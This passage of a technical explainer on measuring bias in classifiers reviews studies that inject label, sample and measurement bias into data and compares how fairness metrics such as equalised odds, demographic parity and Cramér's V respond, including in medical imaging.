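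selection-rate gap = 2 × (accuracy on all images − accuracy on images that break the pattern)

The model that recognises only sex classifies 50% of all images correctly but none of those that break the pattern, and its selection-rate gap is 100 points. So accuracy can reveal dependence only if the auditor compares images that fit the pattern with images that break it, instead of comparing men with women.

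### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A model can misclassify a truly positive person in only one way when there are two classes, but with more classes it can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different mistakes on each. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognises male and female doctors equally often, but labels the women it gets wrong as nurses and the men it gets wrong as surgeons.

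They propose to take one true class at a time and measure how strongly the predicted class depends on the group. Their measure is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

V = √(χ² / (N × DF))

Here χ² is the chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed counts with those expected if group and prediction were independent. N is the number of cases and DF is the degrees of freedom. The calculation uses only cases with the same true label, so it tests separation, the family of metrics that includes equalised odds.

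Albuquerque and colleagues tested the measure on dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes. They trained networks to recognise three shapes in red, green and blue, and removed all the green examples of one shape from the training data but not the test data. Overall accuracy fell from 99.8% to about 89%. Accuracy on green objects fell to about two thirds, as would happen if a model misclassified almost every green example of that shape. Each cell in the table lists the values for classes 0, 1 and 2 in order, using the paper's class labels and rounded to two decimals.

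| Class with no green examples | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Class 0 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.04, 0.48, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Class 1 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.01, 0.22 | 0.01, 0.70, 0.01 |
| Class 2 | 0.28, 0.06, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.04, 0.48 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.70 |

Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that Cramér's V identifies the affected class, while demographic parity and equalised odds spread the effect over other classes. However, the values for classes 0 and 1 appear to be swapped in the demographic parity and equalised odds columns. A model that misses nearly all green objects of class 0 predicts class 0 about 33 percentage points less often for green objects than for other colours, but the closest demographic parity value, 0.32, is listed under class 1. The equalised odds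 values also suggest a swap. They are consistent with the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rate, which should be almost 0.5 for the affected class and at most 0.25 for any other.

With those values swapped back, both standard metrics are highest for the affected class in all three models. Cramér's V is still clearer, because it is close to zero for the other two classes. Demographic parity is also high for the class that receives the wrong predictions, since every object a model fails to assign to one class must go to another.

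Cramér's V also increased with the strength of the bias. For class 1, it was 0.25 with 5,000 green examples of that class left in the training data, 0.49 with 2,000, and 0.70 with none.

Averaging equalised odds values across classes can hide a failure like this. The mean of the three values is about 0.24 when class 0 is affected, but it would be below 0.01 if the same failure occurred in one of 100 classes. Taking the largest value instead avoids this problem.

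Albuquerque and colleagues combine the classes in a third way. Their overall score, SkewSize, is the skewness of the Cramér's V values. It is high when most classes have low values and a few have high ones. But skewness doesn't depend on the overall level, so if every class's value rose by 0.3, SkewSize would stay the same even though the model would be far more biased. The values for individual classes are more informative.

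These values can reveal differences in mistakes where accuracy is nearly equal. Albuquerque and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to name the occupations of people in generated pictures. They compared Cramér's V with the shortfall of the less accurate sex from average accuracy:

| Occupation | Accuracy | Shortfall of the less accurate sex | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
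| Veterinarian | 0.791 | 0.001 | 0.154 |
| Writer | 0.802 | 0.006 | 0.263 |
| Biologist | 0.151 | 0.007 | 0.250 |
| Nurse | 0.517 | 0.358 | 0.728 |
| Philosopher | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.927 |

For the occupation of writer, the model was almost equally accurate for men and women, but its answers still depended on sex. The researchers class this effect as small, which on their scale means between 0.1 and 0.3. They also warn that the image generator may have added its own stereotypes. The largest effects are in occupations where accuracy also differs a lot, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found the worst cases.

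### What binary formulas lose

A binary classifier has two error rates per group, so two gaps are enough to describe any violation of equalised odds. A classifier with three classes has six error rates per group, and one with ten has 90. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes two criteria for comparing groups in this setting. Diagonal Equality requires each group to have the same share of correct predictions within every true class. Off-diagonal Equality requires each group to have the same rate of every specific mistake, such as classifying an emergency patient as routine.

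If Off-diagonal Equality holds exactly, so does full equalised odds. The prediction rates for each true class add up to 100%, so if groups have the same rate of each kind of mistake, they must also have the same rate of correct predictions. Diagonal Equality, which requires only the rates of correct predictions to match, implies full equalised odds only when there are two classes. With three or more, groups can still differ in which wrong classes are predicted. Grazioso and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had nevertheless presented Diagonal Equality as the multi-class form of equalised odds.

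Auditors often avoid the problem by comparing one class with all the others combined, which makes the task binary again but can hide a serious difference. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into prime, subprime and high risk, and rejects those it classifies as high risk. Each group is 45% prime, 5% subprime and 50% high risk. In both groups, the lender classifies 55% of the truly subprime applicants correctly. In one group it upgrades 30% of them to prime and rejects 15%, but in the other it upgrades none and rejects 45%. It treats all other applicants the same way in both groups. The full three-class comparison gives an equalised odds difference of 30 points, but no binary comparison gives more than 3, because subprime applicants are a small part of each combined class.

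Combining classes can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any class. Suppose that in each group the lender rejects 30% of subprime applicants and no prime applicants. If subprime applicants make up half of the creditworthy people in one group and a tenth in the other, the lender wrongly rejects 15% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and 3% in the second. A binary audit would report this as a 12-percentage-point gap in false positive rate.

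Grazioso and colleagues measured such effects in a version of the Adult data with three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared results for men and women. All the columns below use the same predictions. Each multi-class value is the largest gap across the classes.

| Metric | All three classes | Low income, less education against the rest | Low income, more education against the rest | High income against the rest |
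|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.323 | 0.049 | 0.323 | 0.274 |
| Equalised odds | 0.334 | 0.091 | 0.334 | 0.178 |
| Predictive parity | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.125 |

They conclude that the binary approach is unreliable, and an auditor who looked only at low income with less education would miss most of the disparity. But the multi-class demographic parity value is by definition the largest of the three binary values, so an auditor who checked every class and took the largest value would miss nothing on that metric. In this dataset, the same is true of equalised odds. This method would seriously understate the equalised odds disparity only when the largest difference is in a specific mistake, as with the lender.

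A different problem appears in the equal accuracy row, where the accuracy gap is 3.7 points with three classes but 12.5 points when the classes are reduced to high income and the rest. The binary version doesn't count confusion between the two low-income classes as a mistake, so the rate of that confusion must differ between men and women by about 9 points or more. This difference and the 12.5-point gap partly cancel when all mistakes count, much as opposite gaps cancel in the average odds difference.

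Grazioso and colleagues found larger discrepancies in a dataset that records whether university students drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. The gap in predictive parity across four groups defined by gender and international status was 0.63 with all three classes, but 0.23 for a separate model trained only to predict dropout. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because the multi-class version of the metric tests whether predictions of every class are equally reliable across groups, while the binary version tests only predictions of dropout.

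An auditor who checks one attribute at a time can also miss differences between groups. A model that approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else, can have a 50% selection rate for each sex and each race. Grazioso and colleagues therefore treat each combination of attributes as a separate group and report the largest gap between any two groups.

The conflict between equalised odds and demographic parity when base rates differ also has an exception when there are more classes. Grazioso and colleagues prove that a classifier with three or more classes can satisfy both and still be informative if the groups differ only in ways that don't affect its predictions.

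Suppose 10% of the patients in each of two groups are emergencies, but one group has 60% routine and 30% urgent cases and the other has the reverse. A model recognises every emergency and assigns everyone else to routine or urgent by tossing a coin. It predicts 10% emergency, 45% routine and 45% urgent in both groups, and its error rates are also the same in both. The prediction rates and error rates both match only because the model can't distinguish routine from urgent cases, the two classes whose shares differ between the groups. Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be extremely rare in practice.

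## Experiments that build a known bias into the data

Li and colleagues designed training data to push a model towards one kind of group difference. Other researchers start from a cause of unfairness that occurs in real records. They take data with known true labels, or generate data from equations, and distort it in one specified way. They then train a model on the distorted data and check which metrics change. This tests every step from data to model to metric, whereas counting confusion matrices tests only the last one. But a metric may fail to change because the model never learned the bias.

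Most of these experiments use label bias or sample bias. Label bias means that errors in the recorded labels depend on the group. If a school measures misbehaviour by counting suspensions, and teachers suspend Black children more readily for the same behaviour, the records overstate misbehaviour among Black children. Sample bias means that a person's chance of being in the data depends on both group and outcome. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) suggest in *How to be fair?* that this may have happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's fraud data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have reported foreigners more readily.

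Favier and colleagues also describe mathematically what each bias does. Let p be the true probability that a person with certain features is positive, and let q be the corresponding probability in the distorted data:

label bias: q = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p)

sample bias: q / (1 − q) = d × p / (1 − p)

Here a is the share of the group's positives recorded as negative, and b is the share of its negatives recorded as positive. The factor d is how much more likely positives are than negatives to enter the data.

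### Sample bias against label bias

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) uses data on 129,993 US citizens, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. It treats a score of at least 0.5 as truly positive, which gives base rates of 54% for white citizens and 12% for Black citizens.

Experiment B used these data as they were. For Experiment A, the researchers kept only the white citizens and reassigned race at random, so both groups had the same base rate. In each experiment they made four datasets: one without added bias, one with sample bias, one with label bias and one with both.

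- To add sample bias, they included 80% of white citizens with high scores, 20% of white citizens with low scores and all Black citizens.
- To add label bias, they lowered the cut-off for a positive label to 0.3 for white citizens and raised it to 0.7 for Black citizens.

They trained a logistic regression model on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, so the test data had the same bias as the training data. The table shows which bias had more effect on each metric in Experiment A.

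| Metric | What it measures | Larger effect in Experiment A |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | Selection-rate gap | About equal |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of selection rates | About equal |
| Normalised mutual information | Association between prediction and race | About equal |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in true positive rate | About equal |
| Equal mis-opportunity | Gap in false positive rate | Sample bias |
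| Difference in residuals | Selection-rate gap minus the gap in recorded base rates | Label bias |

In Experiment B, most metrics barely changed when the researchers added label bias and changed more when they added sample bias. All six metrics also indicated substantial bias in the dataset to which the researchers had added none.

The groups' different base rates explain this apparent false alarm. Even a perfect model would have a selection-rate gap of 42 points, and an imperfect model with a single cut-off usually has unequal error rates too, as with COMPAS. The metrics correctly measured a difference between the groups, but they could not show whether distorted data caused it.

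Base rates may also explain the weak effect of label bias in Experiment B. Raising the cut-off for Black citizens can remove positive labels from at most 12% of them, compared with up to 54% in Experiment A. Sample bias is not limited in this way, because it multiplies the odds of a positive label among white citizens by four in both experiments, which raises their base rate from 54% to 82%.

The ranking of the two biases also depends on their strength. A sampling rate of 80% and a cut-off of 0.3 can't be compared on a common scale, so a milder sampling scheme could have reversed the ranking. Hinnefeld and Mammo recommend mutual information when base rates differ and sample bias is likely. But that metric also gave a high value for the undistorted data, so an auditor with only one dataset couldn't interpret it without knowing the true base rates.

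### Bias on Demand

Equations give researchers more control than real records. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a generator that creates people one variable at a time. A is the sensitive attribute, with A = 1 for the disadvantaged group. R is a resource such as salary or skill, Q is another characteristic such as neighbourhood, and S is an underlying score that determines the true label Y:

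R = −h₁A + noise

Q = a random whole number whose distribution depends on R and on h₂A

S = αR − γQ − h₃A + noise

Y = 1 if S is above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise

Two further equations produce flawed measurements of the resource and the score:

measured R = R − m₁A + noise

measured S = S − m₂A + noise

The recorded label is 1 if the measured score is above the cut-off. Each h or m value sets the strength of one bias, and zero turns it off. The h values create historical bias, a real disadvantage such as lower pay. The m values create measurement bias, in which the groups are alike but one looks worse in the data. Users can also create representation bias by keeping mainly the low-resource members of the disadvantaged group, or omitted variable bias by leaving R out of the model's inputs.

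Baumann and colleagues trained random forests on data with increasing amounts of bias. They measured overall accuracy, selection rates, and the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and the reliability of positive and negative predictions. They compared predictions with the true Y, even when the model had learned from distorted labels.

| Bias | Model that uses A | Model without A |
|---|---|---|
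| Historical, in the resource | All gaps grow with the bias | No improvement |
| Historical, in the outcome | All gaps grow with the bias | Equal selection rates |
| Measurement, in the resource | Slightly lower accuracy, no added gaps | Lower accuracy still, and gaps on every metric |
| Measurement, in the label | Accuracy falls steadily and gaps appear | Removes the effect of the bias |

Removing the sensitive attribute works when the bias is attached directly to it and no other feature reveals the group. It has no effect when the disadvantage is already in the resource, and it is harmful when the resource is mismeasured, because a model needs the attribute to correct the measurement.

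Enforcing demographic parity removed every gap caused by measurement bias, but under historical bias it lowered accuracy and widened the gaps in true positive rate and predictive value. Baumann and colleagues caution that its success with label bias depends on their simple equations, which lower every score in the disadvantaged group by the same amount. If the distortion also depended on other characteristics, different cut-offs for the two groups would not fully reverse it.

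### Missing people, wrong labels and proxies

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Hinnefeld and Mammo's. They removed up to 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven real datasets and, in a separate experiment, changed up to 100% of that group's positive training labels to negative. They didn't give the models the sensitive attribute, but other features could act as proxies for it. They then tested the models on data without added bias.

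The next table shows the gap in true positive rate, followed by the gap in balanced accuracy. A positive gap means the disadvantaged group has the lower rate. Proxy strength is the probability that a model trained to identify the group ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | No added bias | Whole group removed | All its positives relabelled |
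|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.21, 0.06 | 0.55, 0.23 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36, 0.09 | 0.29, 0.06 | 0.63, 0.21 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.48, 0.14 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09, −0.01 | 0.11, 0.03 | 0.28, 0.05 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17, −0.06 | 0.16, −0.06 | 0.15, 0.05 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.02 |

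(The tabular results are for logistic regression.)

Removing members of the group had little effect in most datasets, while relabelling its positives had a large effect wherever proxies were strong. These results contradict Hinnefeld and Mammo's 2018 study mostly because the two studies define sampling bias differently. Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, which leaves the group's base rate unchanged, whereas Hinnefeld and Mammo's sampling changed the base rate of the white group. The 2018 study also tested its models against the biased labels, which can make label bias harder to detect.

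The results also do not contradict Li and colleagues' synthetic test, where the rare group needed a different cut-off. If the same rule works for both groups, a model can learn it from either group's data.

For the skin images, removing all patients with dark skin from the training data reduced the demographic parity difference from 0.15 to 0.09, an apparent improvement. But the balanced accuracy gap moved from −0.01 to 0.03, because performance had become worse for dark skin than for light skin.

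The earlier algebra gives the gap in false positive rate as the gap in true positive rate minus twice the gap in balanced accuracy. For the Adult data, the false positive rate gap was 0.08 without added bias and 0.09 when all high-earning women in the training data had the wrong label. So almost all the effect of the label bias was on the true positive rate, which fell from 0.53 to 0.05 for women. The equalised odds difference rose from 0.08 to 0.55.

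The plain accuracy gap moved in the opposite direction. Ceccon and colleagues' figures imply that it shrank from about 12 points in women's favour to about 8 once the model was missing nearly all the high-earning women. So few of the women were high earners that these misses had little effect on women's accuracy. An auditor who wanted a smaller accuracy gap would have judged the model fairer after this change.

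When the other features are only weak proxies for the sensitive attribute, bias in one group's labels also affects a model's predictions for the other group. In COMPAS, where not reoffending counts as the positive outcome, relabelling every Black defendant who did not reoffend as a reoffender reduced the logistic regression model's true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. A support vector classifier predicted that everyone would reoffend. As with the earlier models that predicted a single class, only the accuracy gap, 13 percentage points here, would have revealed a problem, even on the unaltered test labels.

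### Loan applicants, patients and generated records

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society in which disadvantages can build up. People in the privileged group start with more wealth and are more likely to have a job, a car and a house. Trusted people join a network of up to three peers, where they can exchange money and gain further trust. People in the protected group are trusted less on average, so they get less from the network.

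When people apply for loans, the simulator can raise the privileged group's scores and lower the protected group's by 40%, 50% or 60%. It can also vary the privileged group's share of the population from 50% to 80%. The researchers ran all 16 combinations, training one classifier on the complete data and another on data that arrived in batches.

The first classifier performed considerably worse for the protected group except when the groups were equally large and the scores unaltered. Even then, it found a smaller share of the qualified applicants in that group. As in Hinnefeld and Mammo's Experiment B, the baseline still included group differences, here in wealth and opportunities. The simulation depicts disadvantage more realistically, but it can't isolate the effect of a single bias.

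In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) created synthetic patient records for a series of stress tests. Each dataset has one main problem, such as very few positive cases in one group, wrong labels near the decision boundary, or clinical measurements that are shifted for one group. The researchers paired each problem with a method designed to correct it. On average, single methods reduced the equalised odds difference by 0.018 and the demographic parity difference by 0.015.

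These averages combine all the scenarios, so they don't show which metric reacted to which bias, even though the metrics appear to behave alike overall. The tests also favour the correction methods, because each dataset has the problem that its method is meant to solve. On real records of patients with an irregular heartbeat, single correction methods reduced the equalised odds difference in only 22% of runs and the demographic parity difference in 27%, and both worsened on average.

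The two metrics also differed widely on the real records. Before any correction, one stroke-prediction model had a demographic parity difference of 0.10 and an equalised odds difference of 0.50 across groups defined by race and sex. Because 15% of the test patients had a stroke, a 50-point gap in true positive rate would change selection rates by only about 7 points.

Language models can introduce bias when they generate training data. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) injected increasing amounts of bias into synthetic records and trained classifiers on them. The gaps in equal opportunity and equalised odds rose steadily, while conventional measures of performance barely changed. One language model's synthetic COMPAS records had a selection-rate gap of 51 points with no injected bias.

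### From biases to gaps

Many of these biases have the same effect as moving a group's cut-off. Hinnefeld and Mammo's sampling made positives four times as likely as negatives to enter the data for white citizens. A model trained on this data that selects anyone with an apparent probability above 50% will select white citizens whose true probability is above 20%. If only one group's cut-off moves from its best position, that group gets a different selection rate and more errors. If the cut-offs of two similar groups move in opposite directions, the extra errors can balance between them, as they did for the strict and lenient driving examiners.

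The size of the groups matters too. Suppose ability ranges evenly from 0 to 100 in two groups, everyone above 50 is qualified, and a biased exam takes ten marks off every member of one group. A model that knows the group can use pass marks of 50 and 40 and make no mistakes. Without that information, it must use one pass mark for everyone:

- If the groups are equally large, no pass mark makes fewer mistakes overall than 45. The model then passes 55% of one group and 45% of the other, and is right about 95% of each. The equalised odds difference is 0.10.
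- If the group with accurate marks is much larger, the best pass mark is 50. The model passes 50% of that group and 40% of the other, and its accuracy is 100% and 90%. The equalised odds difference is 0.20.

The same faulty exam produces only prediction dependence in the first case, but also an accuracy gap in the second. The next table extends this reasoning to the other biases. It assumes that true base rates are equal (except under historical bias) and that researchers test an imperfect model against true labels.

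| Bias in the training data | Selection-rate gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| People missing at random from one group | Usually small | Usually small, unless the group needs a different rule |
| Sampling by outcome in one group | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong labels against one group, with strong proxies | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong labels against one group, with no proxies | No | No, but accuracy falls for everyone |
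| Wrong labels that favour one group and harm the other equally | Yes | Little or none |
| Mismeasured feature, group known to the model | No | No |
| Mismeasured feature, group hidden from the model | Yes | Mainly if one group is much larger |
| Historical disadvantage | Yes | Possible, but not inevitable |

Equalised odds detects every gap in this table except those that come only from base rates. It can't identify what caused the gaps it detects, because different biases can produce the same error rates.

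### When the test labels are also biased

All this assumes the test labels are correct. But auditors usually take training and test data from the same records, so any label bias is in both. Baumann and colleagues describe bank clerks who are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men. Suppose such a bank has 100 male and 100 female borrowers, and 50 of each are creditworthy, but its clerks wrongly record 30 of the creditworthy women as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records exactly approves 50 men and 20 women.

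| | Recorded labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (men, women) | 1, 1 | 1, 0.70 |
| True positive rate | 1, 1 | 1, 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 0.60 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model appears perfect against the recorded labels. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and equal accuracy all hold, because each compares the predictions with labels that contain the same mistakes the model learned. Predictive parity would miss the problem even with true labels, since every woman the model approves is creditworthy. The demographic parity difference is 0.30 in both columns because it uses no labels, but an auditor who trusts the records would attribute the gap to a real difference in repayment.

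Correcting the model can't solve this problem if the correction relies on the same labels. In *Bias on Demand*, adjusting predictions to equalise the true positive rate failed when the labels were mismeasured, because it equalised the rate among people recorded as positive rather than among those who were truly positive.

Real data with two sets of labels show the same problem. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used records of 856 students that include their actual exam results. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against male students and then asked them to guess who would pass. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these guesses and compared several methods for reducing bias. Scoring the models against the guesses instead of the exam results made some standard methods look better than they were.

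*ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar reversal on school performance data. As models became fairer, their accuracy fell when scored on biased labels but rose when scored on unbiased ones. The methods that appeared to balance accuracy and fairness best on the biased labels performed worse than others on the unbiased labels.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to look for label bias without a second set of labels. Their Separation Difference measures whether a model ranks positive cases above negative ones less reliably when the disadvantaged group is involved. Positives mislabelled as negative make this ranking harder because they resemble correctly labelled positives. The measure rose with label bias in nearly all their datasets, though barely in COMPAS. They acknowledge that numbers alone may not distinguish biased data from a real difference between groups.

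More accurate labels would help, even for a small sample. Adriaensen and colleagues estimate how often the bias occurs from cases that have both biased and unbiased labels, then correct for it during training. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers with only a little high-quality data from a disadvantaged group use it mainly for testing, because adding it to the training data often brings little improvement.

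## Medical imaging studies of what models know about the attribute and where group gaps arise

Researchers who simulate tabular data can choose which columns reveal the sensitive attribute. They have less control over images, because an X-ray shows signs of the patient's age and sex along with signs of disease. A neural network trained to detect disease often learns to detect these other signs too, even if its developers never give it the patient's age, sex or race. Detecting them doesn't by itself show that the network treats groups differently.

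### Encoding, use and association

People often run together three claims about such a model:

- The model encodes the attribute. This means that someone could predict the attribute from the model's internal representation, the set of numbers it computes from an image on the way to a prediction.
- The model uses the attribute. Its predictions would change if the signs of the attribute in the image changed and the signs of disease stayed the same.
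- The model's predictions are associated with the attribute. This is prediction dependence, and it is the only one of the three that the demographic parity difference measures.

If a model's predictions are associated with a group, its representation must encode at least some information about that group, because the model computes its predictions from the representation. But a model can encode age without using it. A model that responds only to a disease can also make predictions associated with age, because the disease is more common in older people. Conversely, a school that admits the top tenth of boys and the top tenth of girls uses sex to set two pass marks, but admits both at the same rate.

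Group metrics can't show whether a model uses the attribute. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two lending scenarios. In one, the best score uses the applicant's group directly, adding it to a measure of financial behaviour. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. They choose the probabilities so that score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Equalised odds, demographic parity and every other metric calculated from these three quantities therefore give identical results. To find out whether a model uses the attribute, researchers have to change the model or the data and observe the effect.

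### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment of this kind in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They define a shortcut as an effect of a sensitive attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their main example is a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The sensitive attribute is age.

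To measure how strongly the trained effusion network encoded age, they froze it and fitted a linear model that predicts a patient's age from the network's last internal layer. The linear model's average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age gives 6.4 years. So the effusion network encoded age, but only weakly.

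The researchers then gave the network a second output that predicts age. Training corrects the network based on the errors at each output, and the researchers multiplied the corrections from the age output by a factor between −0.1 and 0.1. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, while a negative factor reverses the corrections, so the network learns to discard information about age. The researchers trained five models with each of 25 factors. If group gaps shrink steadily as the encoding weakens, they conclude that the network is taking a shortcut.

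Age has many values, so they couldn't simply subtract one group's error rates from another's. Instead they fitted an equation for the odds of a positive prediction:

log odds of a positive prediction = c + b × age

They fitted it once to patients who have the condition and once to patients who don't. The separation coefficient is the mean of the absolute values of the two slopes, ½(|b₁| + |b₀|). For a continuous attribute, it is the counterpart of the average absolute odds difference, and it is zero when neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate rises or falls with age. Like that metric, it ignores signs, so it can't show whether older patients get more positive predictions or more wrong ones. It can also miss a model that performs worst for both the youngest and oldest patients.

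A coefficient of s changes the odds by a factor of e^(10s) per decade of age. For a coefficient of 0.0384, the odds change by 47% per decade, which Brown and colleagues describe as a 47% disparity in performance. The rates change less than the odds. A true positive rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and raising those odds by 47% gives a rate of 85%.

To check the method, they removed some X-rays to create a biased dataset, in which patients with effusion were much older than those without it, and a balanced one, in which age and effusion were almost unrelated.

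| | Balanced data | Original data | Biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age with effusion, without effusion | 50.1, 50.0 | 51.3, 48.2 | 55.8, 44.6 |
| Separation coefficient without an age output | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Correlation between age error and separation coefficient | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.22 | −0.67 |

A larger age error means that a model encodes age more weakly, so a negative correlation means that models with weaker age encoding had smaller gaps. This correlation was strong in the biased data, weak in the original data and absent in the balanced data.

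The clearest result comes from comparing models that encoded age about equally well, with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 trained on balanced data had a mean separation coefficient of 0.0016, while the 43 trained on biased data had a mean of 0.0384, 24 times as high. An auditor who measured only how well the models encoded age would have rated the two sets alike.

The researchers tested each set of models on images with the same age pattern as its training data. This would inflate a gap in selection rates, as in Li and colleagues' synthetic test. It affects the separation coefficient much less, because that coefficient compares patients with the same true label.

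In a second dataset, the researchers looked for shortcuts based on race in models that detect an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly had larger violations of equalised odds, and some models with weaker encoding were fairer and just as good at detecting the condition. But when the task was to detect any abnormality in the original chest X-rays, models that encoded age more strongly had smaller gaps.

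The method can also suggest that a gap has a cause other than a shortcut. A network that diagnosed skin conditions was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. It encoded age strongly, and acne patients in its training data were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients. Yet weakening the encoding had no significant effect on the gap (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause, and suggest others, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation is almost as strong as the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data.

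### Simulated brain images

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) deliberately built bias into their data. They deformed a standard three-dimensional brain image to create images of 2,002 simulated people, half of whom have a disease that changes the shape of one small brain region. They also assigned 70% of the people with the disease and 30% of those without it to a "bias group".

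The researchers made three versions of every image. In one, nothing marks members of the bias group. In the other two, members have a second change in shape, either next to the disease region or in the opposite half of the brain. They trained the same network on each version from five random starting points.

The next table shows results for the version without a marker and the version with the marker next to the disease region. Each pair of values lists the bias group first. The selection rates and the last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies and error rates, which imply that about 73% of the bias group and 27% of the others in the test set have the disease.

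| Training | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Equalised odds difference | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 85%, 84% | 85%, 86% | 15%, 16% | 66%, 35% | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Marker | 88%, 87% | 94%, 74% | 27%, 8% | 76%, 26% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Marker, with unlearning | 87%, 86% | 93%, 81% | 27%, 12% | 75%, 31% | 0.14 | 0.44 |
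| Marker, with reweighing | 85%, 84% | 84%, 85% | 14%, 16% | 65%, 35% | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In the first row, predictions are associated with the bias group even though the network can't use the marker, which is absent. The selection rates differ by 31 points because the disease is more common in the bias group.

When the images contain the marker, the network uses it as evidence of disease. It misses 26% of the sick people outside the bias group, up from 14%, and wrongly flags 27% of the healthy people in that group, up from 15%. An auditor who compared only accuracy would see higher accuracy in both groups and a one-point gap between them. Accuracy rises because the marker helps predict disease in these test images. With the marker in the opposite half of the brain, the gaps in true and false positive rates are smaller, at 16 and 11 points.

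Unlearning is a training method that tries to remove information about the group from the representation. Afterwards, a classifier attached to the network could identify the bias group no better than chance, but much of the gap remained. The representation must still have contained information about the group, because guessing that everyone with a positive prediction was in the bias group, and everyone else was not, would be right about 72% of the time. So a representation may still encode an attribute even when a classifier can't identify the attribute from it.

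Reweighing worked much better. It gives rare combinations of group and disease more weight in training, so the marker no longer helps the network predict the disease. Equalised odds then held almost exactly, and overall accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.3%, which is about the accuracy reached without a marker. The demographic parity difference was still 0.30 because the disease was more common in the bias group.

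Stanley and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group. Even on the images without a marker, true positive rates differed by 23 points between groups and false positive rates by 19 points. The models could learn nothing about their groups except how common the disease was. The bias group's model was trained mostly on images of sick people and predicted disease more readily.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model that doesn't use the attribute satisfies equalised odds if groups differ only in how common a disease is, and sick people look the same in every group, as do healthy people. But knowing the attribute improves prediction in this case, so the most accurate model uses it and generally violates equalised odds. If the disease looks different in different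 groups, or the groups differ in other features that affect risk, even a model that ignores the attribute may have unequal error rates.

### Corrupting one group's data

If encoding can lead to shortcuts, removing it may seem a natural remedy. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, tested this on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They had five datasets and compared two groups at a time, defined by sex, race, age or skin type. In the training data for one group, they altered half of the positive cases in one of three ways:

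- They blurred the images.
- They removed the cases from the dataset.
- They labelled the cases negative.

They did not change the other group's data. On each version, they trained an ordinary network and a network with an added penalty for encoding the attribute. They then compared each group's accuracy on unaltered test images across 660 training runs.

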